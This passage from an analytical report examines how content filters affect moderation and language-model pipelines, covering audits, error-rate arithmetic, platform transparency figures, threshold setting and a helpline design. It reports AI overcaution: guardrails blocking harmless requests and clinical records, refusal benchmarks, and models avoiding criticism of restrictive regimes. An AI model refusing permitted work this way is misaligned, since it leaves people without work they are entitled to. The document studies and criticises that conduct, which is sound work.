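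Mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, with no significant difference between groups. Participants did rate the altered comments as less hateful, and 75% of those who saw only softened expressions said this had protected them. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time and the effort of guessing the original words may have cancelled out the benefit. They also note that the session was short, and that an effect might appear over a full working day.

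Participants could often guess the insult behind a mild phrase, and one said she had often imagined the worst and deleted the comment. Such guessing may have helped the groups who saw softened text catch more hate speech, but it also means judging commenters on words they may not have written.

Guessing failed when the slur also named the target. If the software hid "Feminazi" or replaced it with a neutral term, the comment could look like ordinary criticism. Participants who couldn't open the originals said in interviews that they wanted to delete some comments they had kept. Participants with access to the originals could catch such terms.

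Appeals are also a problem, because an author will defend the original wording to a moderator who may have read only the milder version. Moderators may not read the original even when it is available. One participant found it less stressful not to look and opened an original expression only twice. A platform that uses such a tool could show the original automatically before a moderator confirms a deletion or rules on an appeal, and leave the rest of the queue softened.

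## Measuring what a filter removes

A moderator who reads only a softened comment can't tell what the software took out. An operator who keeps only filtered text has the same problem with the whole pipeline. To measure the loss, an operator needs the original texts, people who can judge them, and a way to check whether the filter changed anything later on. An audit can go in this order:

1. Log every action the filter takes, with the original text, the score, the filter's version and what the next system received.
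2. Draw a random sample of the texts the filter flagged or removed, and another of those it passed.
3. Have people who know the language and the setting judge both samples.
4. Compare flag rates and error rates by group, topic and language.
5. Run the later task, such as sorting messages by urgency, with and without the filter.
6. Repeat the audit whenever the provider updates the filter.

### Sampling and judging

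The flagged sample gives the filter's precision, and the passed sample shows what the filter missed. Because violations are rare in passed text, a small random sample may contain none. Twitter therefore drew two kinds of sample for its abuse model. Yee and colleagues report that 2.1% of the tweets in the random sample were abusive, against 30% in a sample of tweets that already had high scores or seemed likely to be reported. Auditors can review fewer texts to find abuse with the second kind, but to estimate rates from it they have to give less weight to the texts that were more likely to be picked.

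Twitter's random sample was weighted toward tweets with many views. That makes sense for estimating how much abuse readers see, but an audit of what writers lose should give every text the same chance of being sampled.

Judges should get flagged and passed texts mixed together, without being told which are which. For each text, they should decide whether it breaks the rule and whether someone who received only the filtered version would misunderstand the writer. The second question identifies texts that were correctly flagged but still lost meaning when filtered. Twitter had five people label each tweet and used the majority label. A three-to-two majority on a reclaimed slur leaves the answer in doubt, so an auditor should keep the individual votes too.

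Operators often don't know who wrote a text, so they can't directly compare error rates by author group. They can instead compare texts by the words they contain, as the C4 study did with pointwise mutual information, or by the people they mention, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did. For small groups, a few removals can still change the rate noticeably. Each of Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples had about 5,300 mentions of women in the post-colonial group, and Perspective removed 0.11% of them, or about six. One more removal per sample would have raised the rate to 0.13%.

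Filters also change without warning. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025. A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed it, but an operator who ran the same few hundred texts through the filter every day might have noticed. Twitter changed its model while Yee and colleagues were auditing it, so they found the problem words in one version and measured the bias in another.

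### How a low error rate can mean mostly wrong flags

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 1% are abusive. It catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 29,700 | 38,700 |
| Passed | 1,000 | 960,300 | 961,300 |

The filter flags 90% of abusive messages and only 3% of harmless ones, but because just 1% of messages are abusive, only 23% of its flags are correct. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it classifies correctly, is still 97%. A filter that never flagged anything would reach 99%, so accuracy is nearly useless here.

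The same thing happened with Twitter's model. It scored a randomly chosen abusive tweet higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 96% of the time. But only about 4% of the test tweets were abusive, and the model's precision, averaged over levels of recall, was about 0.66.

Now suppose that 10% of the messages are in a dialect for which the false positive rate is 6% instead of 3%. Abuse is equally common in both groups.

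| | Dialect | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Right flags | 900 | 8,100 |
| Wrong flags | 5,940 | 26,730 |
| Precision | 13% | 23% |

Dialect speakers receive all 2,970 additional wrong flags. They send 10% of the messages but receive 18% of the wrong flags. Overall precision falls only slightly, from 23.3% to 21.6%. An auditor who judged 400 randomly chosen flagged messages couldn't detect this drop, because the margin of error would be about 4 points. Only about 66 of the 400 would be in the dialect, so the auditor should sample the dialect separately.

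One group's messages might really contain more abuse than another's, so the auditor should compare the share of each group's harmless messages that the filter flags. Estimating that share requires a sample of flagged messages and a sample of unflagged ones.

### Running the task with the filter on and off

None of these rates measures loss of meaning. To measure that, an operator has to run the same inputs through the pipeline with the filter on and again with it off, and compare the final answers or decisions. Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, the prompt and the settings. The operator should use saved messages, so that nobody receives the unfiltered output.

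Take the clinic whose language model sorts voice messages by urgency. In this invented test, staff pick 500 messages from which the filter deleted a swear word, and run both versions:

| | Urgent with filter on | Not urgent with filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent with filter off | 180 | 24 |
| Not urgent with filter off | 6 | 290 |

With the filter on, 186 messages count as urgent instead of 204. Those totals differ by 18, but the filtered and unfiltered runs disagree on 30 messages, 24 in one direction and 6 in the other. If the filter had no effect, changes should go both ways about equally often. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would then turn up in roughly one test in 700. (Statisticians know this comparison as McNemar's test.)

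Some of the 30 changes may still be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. So the clinic should run the unfiltered messages a second time. If the two unfiltered runs differ on 8 messages, the filter probably caused about 22 of the 30 changes. Cachola and colleagues' comparison of tweets with and without their swear words lacked this control.

The filter may have improved some of the 30 changed decisions, perhaps because swearing had led the model to overrate a minor complaint. A nurse should read the original messages and judge which decision was right in each case, without knowing which run produced it. If the nurse prefers the unfiltered decision in 23 cases and the filtered one in 7, the filter has made 23 decisions worse and 7 better.

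If the filter blocks a message, the clinic should record "no decision" as a separate result. Dropping blocked messages would bias the test, as it does in studies of clinical notes. If the later task produces a summary instead of a decision, the operator can answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether the customer reported an insult, from the summaries made with and without the filter, and compare the answers.

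An operator who can't switch the filter off may still be able to make a filtered and an unfiltered copy of each text and give both to a model on their own machine. This shows how the filter's edits affect that model, though perhaps not how they affect the hosted one. Testing a training-data filter this way means training two models on different versions of the data, as Welbl and colleagues did, and few operators can afford that.

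### How many texts a test needs

The number of messages depends on how many decisions change and how lopsided the changes are:

n ≈ 7.85 × c / d²

c is the share of decisions that change in either direction, and d is the difference between the shares that change in each direction. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Changed to "not urgent" | Changed to "urgent" | Messages needed |
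|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 1.2% | about 360 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,350 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | about 11,800 |

With pairing, the clinic needs far fewer messages. To detect the one-point difference in the second row by comparing two separate groups, one with 40% urgent messages and the other with 39%, it would need about 37,500 messages in each group.

An evaluation can save more by leaving out messages that the filter doesn't alter. If the filter alters 5% of the 2,350 messages, only about 120 differ between the runs. Results for the others can change only through noise, so running just the altered messages gives nearly the same information.

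Rare but serious errors are harder to rule out. If a reviewer reads 100 blocked messages and none comes from someone in danger, the true share could still be as high as 3%.

### Why similarity scores can miss the loss

Using software to compare the filtered text with the original would take much less work than running the later task, but it could miss an important loss of meaning. Suppose an employee reports, "My supervisor called me a `***` in front of the whole team." Eleven of the twelve words survive, so an embedding model would probably give the two versions a high similarity score, even though a reader could no longer tell whether the missing word was a racial slur or "liar".

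A similarity score compares whole texts without accounting for which word the next reader needs. Averaging makes this worse, because a mean of 0.98 over 1,000 complaints could include 20 that lost their one important word. A score can also be too low, since a good paraphrase can keep the meaning while sharing few words with the original. Similarity scores are useful for finding texts that changed a lot, but texts with high scores still need the paired test.

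### Ready-made tests

An operator without logs can start with a public test set. The most useful sets pair harmful texts with harmless ones that use similar words, so a filter reacting only to the words gets half of them wrong.

HateCheck, from 2021, is the best-known test set for hate speech. It has 3,728 short English texts about seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, and sorts them by what they test, such as reclaimed slurs, harmless swearing or insults with altered spelling. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) ran it on four current language models and used links between the texts to form 2,046 pairs. The change in wording should change the verdict in 600 of those pairs and leave it the same in the other 1,446.

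Error rates for each category of text are more useful than a total score. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports them for three older models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 was wrong on only 6% of harmless texts with swear words, but on 71% of those with reclaimed slurs and 94% of those that quote hate speech to condemn it. Mistral and Flan-T5 got 77% and 85% of such quotations wrong. A company that screened harassment complaints with one of these models would probably flag many employees for repeating what someone said to them. Mistral also missed 39% of the hateful texts with slurs, so it let hate speech through as well as flagging harmless text.

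*SEAHateCheck* (2026) adapts the method to Southeast Asia, with up to 27 kinds of test per language. It covers Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese, Tamil, Mandarin and Singlish. Local experts helped fit the texts to each country, because a translation of the English set would have missed how slurs and their harmless uses differ from place to place.

Two other sets test whether a chatbot refuses harmless requests. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are meant to be safe, including a harder subset of about 1,000. It also has 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Language models wrote and checked the OR-Bench prompts, so some of those labeled safe may be debatable. Neither set focuses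 on one profession, so the newer refusal tests in biology and mental health are better for operators in those fields.

All three older sets are public and developers may have trained on them, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. HateCheck's texts are also short, invented and mostly hateful, so precision on it doesn't carry over to real traffic. Since these tests record only the flag or the refusal, an operator still needs a paired test to find out what happens afterwards. The operator can write contrasting pairs from its own logs, such as a support agent insulting a customer and a customer quoting the insult.

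### What Meta reports

In January 2025, Meta announced looser moderation and estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about 50% from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated this figure.

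A company can make fewer mistakes by removing less content, without judging it any better. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period, which would cut wrongful removals by about half if precision stayed the same. The digital rights organisation SMEX also argues that the new policies changed how Meta assesses and reports violations such as hate speech, so the figures probably don't reflect what happens on its platforms.

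Meta has since begun to publish precision figures. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% and 92% by the end of the first half of 2026. The company also says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. This is compatible with the precision figures, but the percentage is small mainly because it counts all content, and most posts never come close to triggering a filter. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million.

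Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label a sample of the removed content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. They judge each item against Meta's own rules, so if a rule bans a word that a group uses affectionately, removing an affectionate use counts as correct.

A single global precision figure also depends mostly on whatever Meta removes most. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 10 million violent posts with 50% precision, its overall precision would still be 93.5%. Meta avoids this error when it counts mistakes, because it estimates them separately for each type of harm before adding them up, but the headline precision figures aren't broken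 down this way.

### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a standard format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results for the second half of 2025. The last column below shows how often users' complaints led the platform to at least partly reverse a decision, and comes from a Danish government report, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026).

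| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Complaints leading to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 30% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 40% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 69% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 28% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 12% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 46% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 6% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 27% |

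YouTube's filters can't really be hundreds of times worse than TikTok's at finding violations. The likely explanation is that the companies tested them on very different material, and simple arithmetic supports this. If all three of a platform's figures come from the same texts, they determine what share of those texts broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

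The share of content that broke the rules is about 1% for YouTube and about 96% for TikTok. TikTok seems to have tested its system almost entirely on rule-breaking content, which makes high precision easy to achieve. Its figures also imply that the system flagged more than half of the few harmless items. For Snapchat, the formula gives an impossible 145%, so its three figures can't all describe the same texts.

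The reports also omit much of what an audit needs. Platforms are supposed to give these rates for each official EU language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country, Pinterest gave them by neither language nor country, and X covered only seven languages. A platform's filter could therefore work well in English and badly in Latvian without the reports showing it. The reports also do not give error rates by dialect or speaker. Because the figures concern platforms' moderation, they are little help to a hospital or call centre choosing a filter.

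Reversals on appeal come closer to showing harm to users. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the law. But people appeal only if they notice a decision and think it worth contesting, so 30% is not the error rate of all decisions. A high rate may also reflect a generous appeals process. X's reversal rate of 6% is low mainly because three quarters of complaints never reached a decision, according to the Danish report.

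### Missing originals, privacy and strain on judges

Many operators will find that they don't have the original, unfiltered texts. A speech service, for example, may have masked words before anyone saved the transcript. If the recording still exists, the operator can transcribe it again without the mask. Otherwise, it can only start logging now, perhaps by keeping the originals of a small random sample of texts for a few weeks. Training data filters are easier for outsiders to study because they can run a published filter on public web pages, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did.

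Filters remove some of the most private texts, such as accounts of abuse or suicidal thoughts. An audit log of these texts therefore needs stricter access controls than ordinary logs and a fixed deletion date. Taking out names and addresses helps, as long as the judges can still understand the text. A hospital can have its own clinicians judge the notes so that they stay within the hospital. Asking writers for their ethnicity or sexual orientation would make it easier to compare groups but create another sensitive record.

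Judging flagged text is also unpleasant work. In the example with a million messages, 1% of all messages are abusive, but 23% of the flagged ones are. Mixing the flagged texts with an equal number of passed ones lowers that share to about 12% and also hides the filter's verdict. The best judges of a slur are often members of the group it targets, and they would be reading abuse aimed at people like themselves. The operator can't soften the texts the way HateBuffer did for moderators, because the judges have to assess the words that the filter removed. The operator can keep sessions short, let people skip texts, and make the sample no larger than the calculation requires.

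## Choosing what a filter should do with flagged text

Once an audit finds what a filter gets wrong, the operator can retrain or replace the filter, which is slow, or change what it does with flagged text, which may only require adjusting one setting. A mediocre classifier that only tags text can do less damage than a good one that deletes it.

### What each action keeps

| Action | What survives | Whom it protects | Main cost |
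|---|---|---|---|
| Tag the text and keep the original | Everything | Nobody, until a later step acts on the tag | Harmful text stays in the pipeline |
| Mask the word with a label, such as `[racial slur]` | The sentence and the kind of word | Readers who don't need the exact word | A wrong label misleads |
| Send the text to a person or specialist system | Everything | The writer and anyone a wrong decision would hurt | Delay, wages and strain on reviewers |
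| Block the text and give a reason | Only the sender's own copy | Later systems and readers | The sender has to try again, and abusers learn from the reason |
| Delete | Nothing | Later readers and people the text exposes | Nobody can check or undo it |

Tagging is usually the best choice inside a pipeline, because the operator can make a masked or shortened copy from tagged text at any time but can't recover a deleted word. In Amazon Web Services' example, the word "profane" stays in the transcript with a marker beside it, and the company suggests using such markers for quick substitutions and edits. Tagging is the wrong choice for text that goes straight to the public, because it leaves the flagged words visible.

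Masking with a label suits readers who need to know what happened but not the exact word. A manager counting harassment complaints can work from "My supervisor called me a `[racial slur]`", but the investigator of that complaint needs the original. Labels can also make an error more convincing. If speech recognition software transcribes "beach towel" as "bitch towel", asterisks leave some doubt about the missing word, while "`[insult]` towel" suggests that the speaker used an insult.

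Sending flagged text to a human reviewer makes sense when the text is ambiguous and a mistake would be serious, as with a possible threat or a child's account of abuse, but it isn't practical for millions of posts a day.

Blocking works best when the sender can still respond. If a filter blocks a doctor's dictation, the doctor can type the note instead, but someone who left a voice message never finds out that a filter stopped it. The block notice should normally name the category of flagged content and say how to reach a person. Naming the exact word would save honest senders time, but it would also show abusive senders which spelling to change.

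Deleting flagged text is right when no later step needs it and keeping it is itself a risk. Examples include a card number read aloud during a complaint call and instructions in training data for weaponising a pathogen. Deletion also suits sentences that transcription software invents during silence, though someone should check them against the recording first.

### Setting the threshold from two costs

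An operator can calculate how sure a filter should be before it removes a text. Let p be the probability that the text is harmful, L the cost of losing a harmless text, and M the cost of letting a harmful one through. Removing the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, because the loss occurs only if the text was harmless. Keeping it has an expected cost of p × M. Removal is therefore cheaper when

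p × M > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (L + M)

Only the ratio of the two penalties matters. In a children's chat, losing a harmless message might carry a penalty of 1, and letting a harmful one through a penalty of 9. In a clinical transcript, the penalties might be reversed. The last two columns show the expected penalties for a text with a 30% chance of being harmful.

| | L | M | Remove if p is above | Cost of removing | Cost of keeping |
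|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's chat | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Clinical transcript | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

The chat should remove this text and the clinic should keep it, even though both have the same estimate of the risk.

Human review adds a third option. Suppose a review carries a loss of 0.3 on the same scale and the reviewer always decides correctly. In the children's chat, review then has a lower expected loss than letting the message through when p is above about 0.03, and a lower expected loss than removing it when p is below 0.7. The filter should therefore send messages with p between those values to a moderator. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range.

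The formula leaves out the value lost when the filter removes a harmful text. For example, removing a harassment complaint that quotes a slur also removes the evidence of harassment. If this loss is K, the threshold rises to L / (L + M − K). If K is at least as large as M, the filter should never remove the text, however high the probability that it is harmful.

L is also an average. Most lost messages in a children's chat are jokes and gossip, but one might be from a child saying that an adult hits them. A chat operator can keep the low threshold and still avoid the worst loss by hiding such a message from other children and sending it to a moderator.

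### Why a score of 0.1 may not mean 10%

The formula works only with true probabilities, so the filter's scores must be calibrated. For example, about 30% of the texts that score 0.3 should be harmful. Calibration can fail simply because harmful text is rarer in use than in training.

Suppose developers train a classifier on a set in which half the texts are harmful, and its scores are calibrated on that set. The operator then uses it in a chat where 1% of messages are harmful. If the two kinds of text otherwise look the same as in training, the odds of harm for any score fall by a factor of 99:

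| Score | Probability of harm in training | Probability of harm in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 8.3% |

An operator who set the threshold at 0.1 would remove messages with as little as about a 1 in 900 chance of being harmful. To act at a true probability of 10%, the operator would need a threshold of about 0.92. A clinic with the same classifier and the same 1% rate would need a threshold of about 0.999 to act at 90%.

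The operator can correct this by having people judge a sample of its own texts at each score, then finding the score where the share of harmful texts crosses the chosen threshold. It should repeat the check when its users or the filter change.

Microsoft's severity grades measure how bad the content is, which has more to do with M than with p. A mild insult can get a low grade even when the filter has high confidence that it is an insult. No setting on the severity scale corresponds to "act above 10%", so the operator has to check a sample to find out how often each grade is right.

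### Looser rules for text the user supplied

Asking a model to translate a threat is different from asking it to write one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that when a user pastes in a text, models should carry out "limited requests to transform or analyze" it, even where they would refuse to write something similar from scratch. The rule covers translating, paraphrasing, summarising and classifying.

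OpenAI reasons that translating or reformatting a text the user already has gives them little extra ability to do harm, especially since many simpler tools can do the same. It also notes that such requests have legitimate uses, including content moderation. In one of its examples, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it. The model should translate the question, and refusing counts as a violation.

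The exception does not let the model fill in missing parts, correct instructions for causing harm, or fetch a text that the user has only linked to. An earlier version of the document also ruled out any transformation of sexual content involving minors, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version reorganised around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar in practice to the old one.

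OpenAI's argument is convincing when the result goes back to the person who supplied the text. It is weaker when the result reaches new readers, since a translated hate leaflet can reach people who couldn't read the original. A pipeline's operator should therefore consider who receives the output as well as who supplied the input. A transcript of a caller's abuse adds little risk if only the call centre's staff read it, but more if it appears on a public website.

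The rule also applies only to the model. OpenAI reserves the right to block specific requests by other means, and a company that hosts the model can add its own filter. A model that would summarise a psychiatric note can't do so if a filter blocks the note before it reaches the model.

Apple makes a similar distinction for the language model that runs on its own devices. Developers can choose a setting called "permissiveContentTransformations". In a code comment, the developer theoknock describes it as allowing transformations such as summarisation, "including potentially unsafe input". *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer's post on Apple's forum, notes that the setting doesn't apply when the model fills in a data structure defined by the app.

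This gap matters for pipelines because software usually needs structured output. An app could have the model summarise a distressed message under the looser rule, but asking it to fill in "urgency" and "reason" fields from the same message would fall under the stricter one. The app could instead ask for plain text and extract the fields itself, though that is more likely to break.

Another forum post, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, reports that the guardrail blocked "Tell me about Judd Trump" despite the permissive setting. Judd Trump is a snooker player, and his surname may have been the cause. The request was for new text in a fixed structure, which the permissive setting probably didn't cover.

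### One strict filter or a setting for each use

A provider has good reasons to give every customer the same strict filter. It usually can't see who is using the model, and a child may be using a parent's account. If the provider exempts a customer and someone dies, it may have to explain the exemption in court, while wrongly blocking a note is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Uniform settings are also easier to test. Microsoft lets any customer choose one of three filter levels for each of four categories, separately for prompts and answers. That already allows 3^8, or 6,561, combinations, which is too many to test. Exemptions also attract abuse, because a label such as "written by a clinician" is easy to fake.

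Exemptions can favour powerful people too. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, says platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. It wants platforms to apply the same rules to every account, whatever its reach. CyberWell gives examples of the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

CyberWell's examples also show that equal treatment can take context into account. One Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust used a juice box emoji as code for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A strict word list would miss the video, and adding the emoji to the list would block posts about school lunches.

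In tests of chatbots on questions about suicide, consumer apps answered the riskiest questions far less often than the same companies' developer interfaces did. This is the best evidence for strict defaults, but it doesn't show that a hospital with trained staff should have to keep them.

There is also substantial evidence against a single strict filter. Hosted filters have blocked clinical records that researchers needed. Microsoft's definitions suggest that its strictest setting, which blocks the "low" grade, would remove text that defends identity groups, slurs quoted in dictionaries, accounts of people's experiences of violence, and medical prescriptions and diagnoses, which are listed under sexual content. Even the default setting blocks the "medium" grade, which includes historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it. The classifiers may be more lenient in practice, since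 the "safe" grade also covers education, history and medicine.

Under the cost formula, a compromise threshold doesn't solve this. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the children's chat lets through texts with a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.5 that it should remove, and the clinic's filter removes texts between 0.5 and 0.9 that it should keep. Moving the threshold to reduce errors in one increases errors in the other.

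A better compromise is a small set of fixed rules combined with adjustable defaults. In OpenAI's 2025 document, nobody can override the rules against helping with weapons of mass destruction, but a user can override the default against swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Age-based settings depend on the provider knowing users' ages, so a provider that is unsure has to decide whether it is worse to treat an adult as a teenager or a teenager as an adult.

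For catastrophic risks, the case for a uniform filter is strong, because the potential harm is so large that even a very small probability of it justifies blocking. For swear words, quoted slurs and clinical descriptions of self-harm, the filter's setting should depend on the operator's use. It is reasonable to require an operator who wants a looser setting to show who reads the output and what happens to flagged text.

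### When the provider owns the filter

Operators can choose a setting only if the provider offers it. OpenAI's 2025 document says it gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market." Such competition works when users can compare products and leave, but a patient can't choose the software that summarises their appointment and may not know it exists.

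The provider can also change the filter after the operator has built a product on it. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* describes an app in Apple's store that turned users' text into structured data. Around the release of iOS 26.5, users began to complain, and requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier returned guardrail errors. If Apple did change the filter, the app's developer had no say in the change and learned about it from customers.

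Complaints can take time to have an effect. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer reports that Apple's model rejected any news article about someone dying. An Apple employee replied that the responsible team was investigating.

An operator can ask a provider for advance notice of changes, a way to keep using an older version, and a named contact for urgent errors. The operator should also get any exemption in writing before building the product. If the provider refuses and blocking a text could hurt someone, the operator needs another way to process the text, such as a local model or a person.

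Model providers also make choices that no operator asked for. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board tested widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI with requests that included critical flyers and poems. The models were significantly less likely to criticise restrictive political regimes. Because the test covered what models write, it doesn't show that they would also remove such criticism as moderators. A platform that plans to use one of them for moderation should test whether it does.

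The Oversight Board is an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's moderation. Meta must follow its decisions on individual posts, but has to respond to its policy recommendations without having to adopt them. After Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation, the Board said in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that it was concerned about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms". It called for independent oversight and regular audits based on actual performance.

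The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists benefits of language models, such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also lists risks, including bias, invented facts, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and failures during crises. On October 1, the Board opened a public consultation on the subject.

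The Board asks how such systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and how platforms should route posts and escalate them to people. It also asks about images and less-resourced languages, explanations and appeals, tests and audits, and how to use context without adding bias. The resulting report is meant to guide all companies that moderate with language models.

The Oversight Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may know more than outside researchers. Those researchers will have trouble checking conclusions that rest on unpublished data. The Board has no power over other companies, so they can ignore its guidance. Its questions are also about social media, where users might appeal the removal of a post, while a caller whose words disappear from a transcript usually has nothing to appeal against.

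### A helpline that transcribes, summarises and triages calls

Suppose a helpline records a short message from each caller. Software transcribes it, a language model summarises it for the counsellor, and another model sets the order of callbacks. One caller says: "He called me a dyke again. I'm so fucking tired. I don't want to wake up tomorrow."

The slur is evidence of abuse, the swear word shows how exhausted the caller is, and the last sentence may express a suicidal wish. Filters for hate, profanity and self-harm could each flag one of these, and could be correct under their rules. But the caller isn't attacking anyone, and only trained staff will read the transcript. L is therefore very high and M very low, so the helpline shouldn't remove anything she said.

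| Stage | What the filter does | If something fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Tags words and keeps them | A person listens to the recording |
| Summary | Tags the transcript without blocking it | The counsellor gets the full transcript |
| Triage | Raises an alert and never lowers a caller's priority | The call goes to the front of the queue |
| Automatic text message to the caller | Blocks anything doubtful | The caller gets a message that counsellors wrote in advance |

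The summariser only transforms text that the helpline supplied, so the looser rule fits. The helpline should instruct it to quote exactly any words about danger or abuse. The triage model should read the full transcript, because a mild summary could hide the last sentence. If the provider's filter can't be set to tag text without blocking it, the helpline should run the model itself or find another provider.

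The same formula works for triage alerts, with L as the harm from a needless early call and M as the harm from missing someone in danger. If M is 49 times L, the helpline should raise an alert when the probability of danger is above 1 in 50, or 2%. On a busy night, a needless call also delays someone else. If that delay makes the needless call five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 5 / 54, or about 9%. Callers below the threshold still get a call, but later. Before relying on either threshold, the helpline has to compare the model's scores with counsellors' judgments of past calls.

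The text message needs the opposite setting from the transcript. It is new text that goes to someone who may be in danger, and blocking it does little harm because a prewritten message can replace it. The helpline can therefore use a low threshold for blocking doubtful messages, as long as a block doesn't cancel the call.

Staff may prefer not to read slurs all day, so the screen can cover them with a labelled mask that opens with a click. For this caller, though, the counsellor should see the original words before dialling. After the call, the helpline can delete names and phone numbers from the copies it keeps for training new staff.
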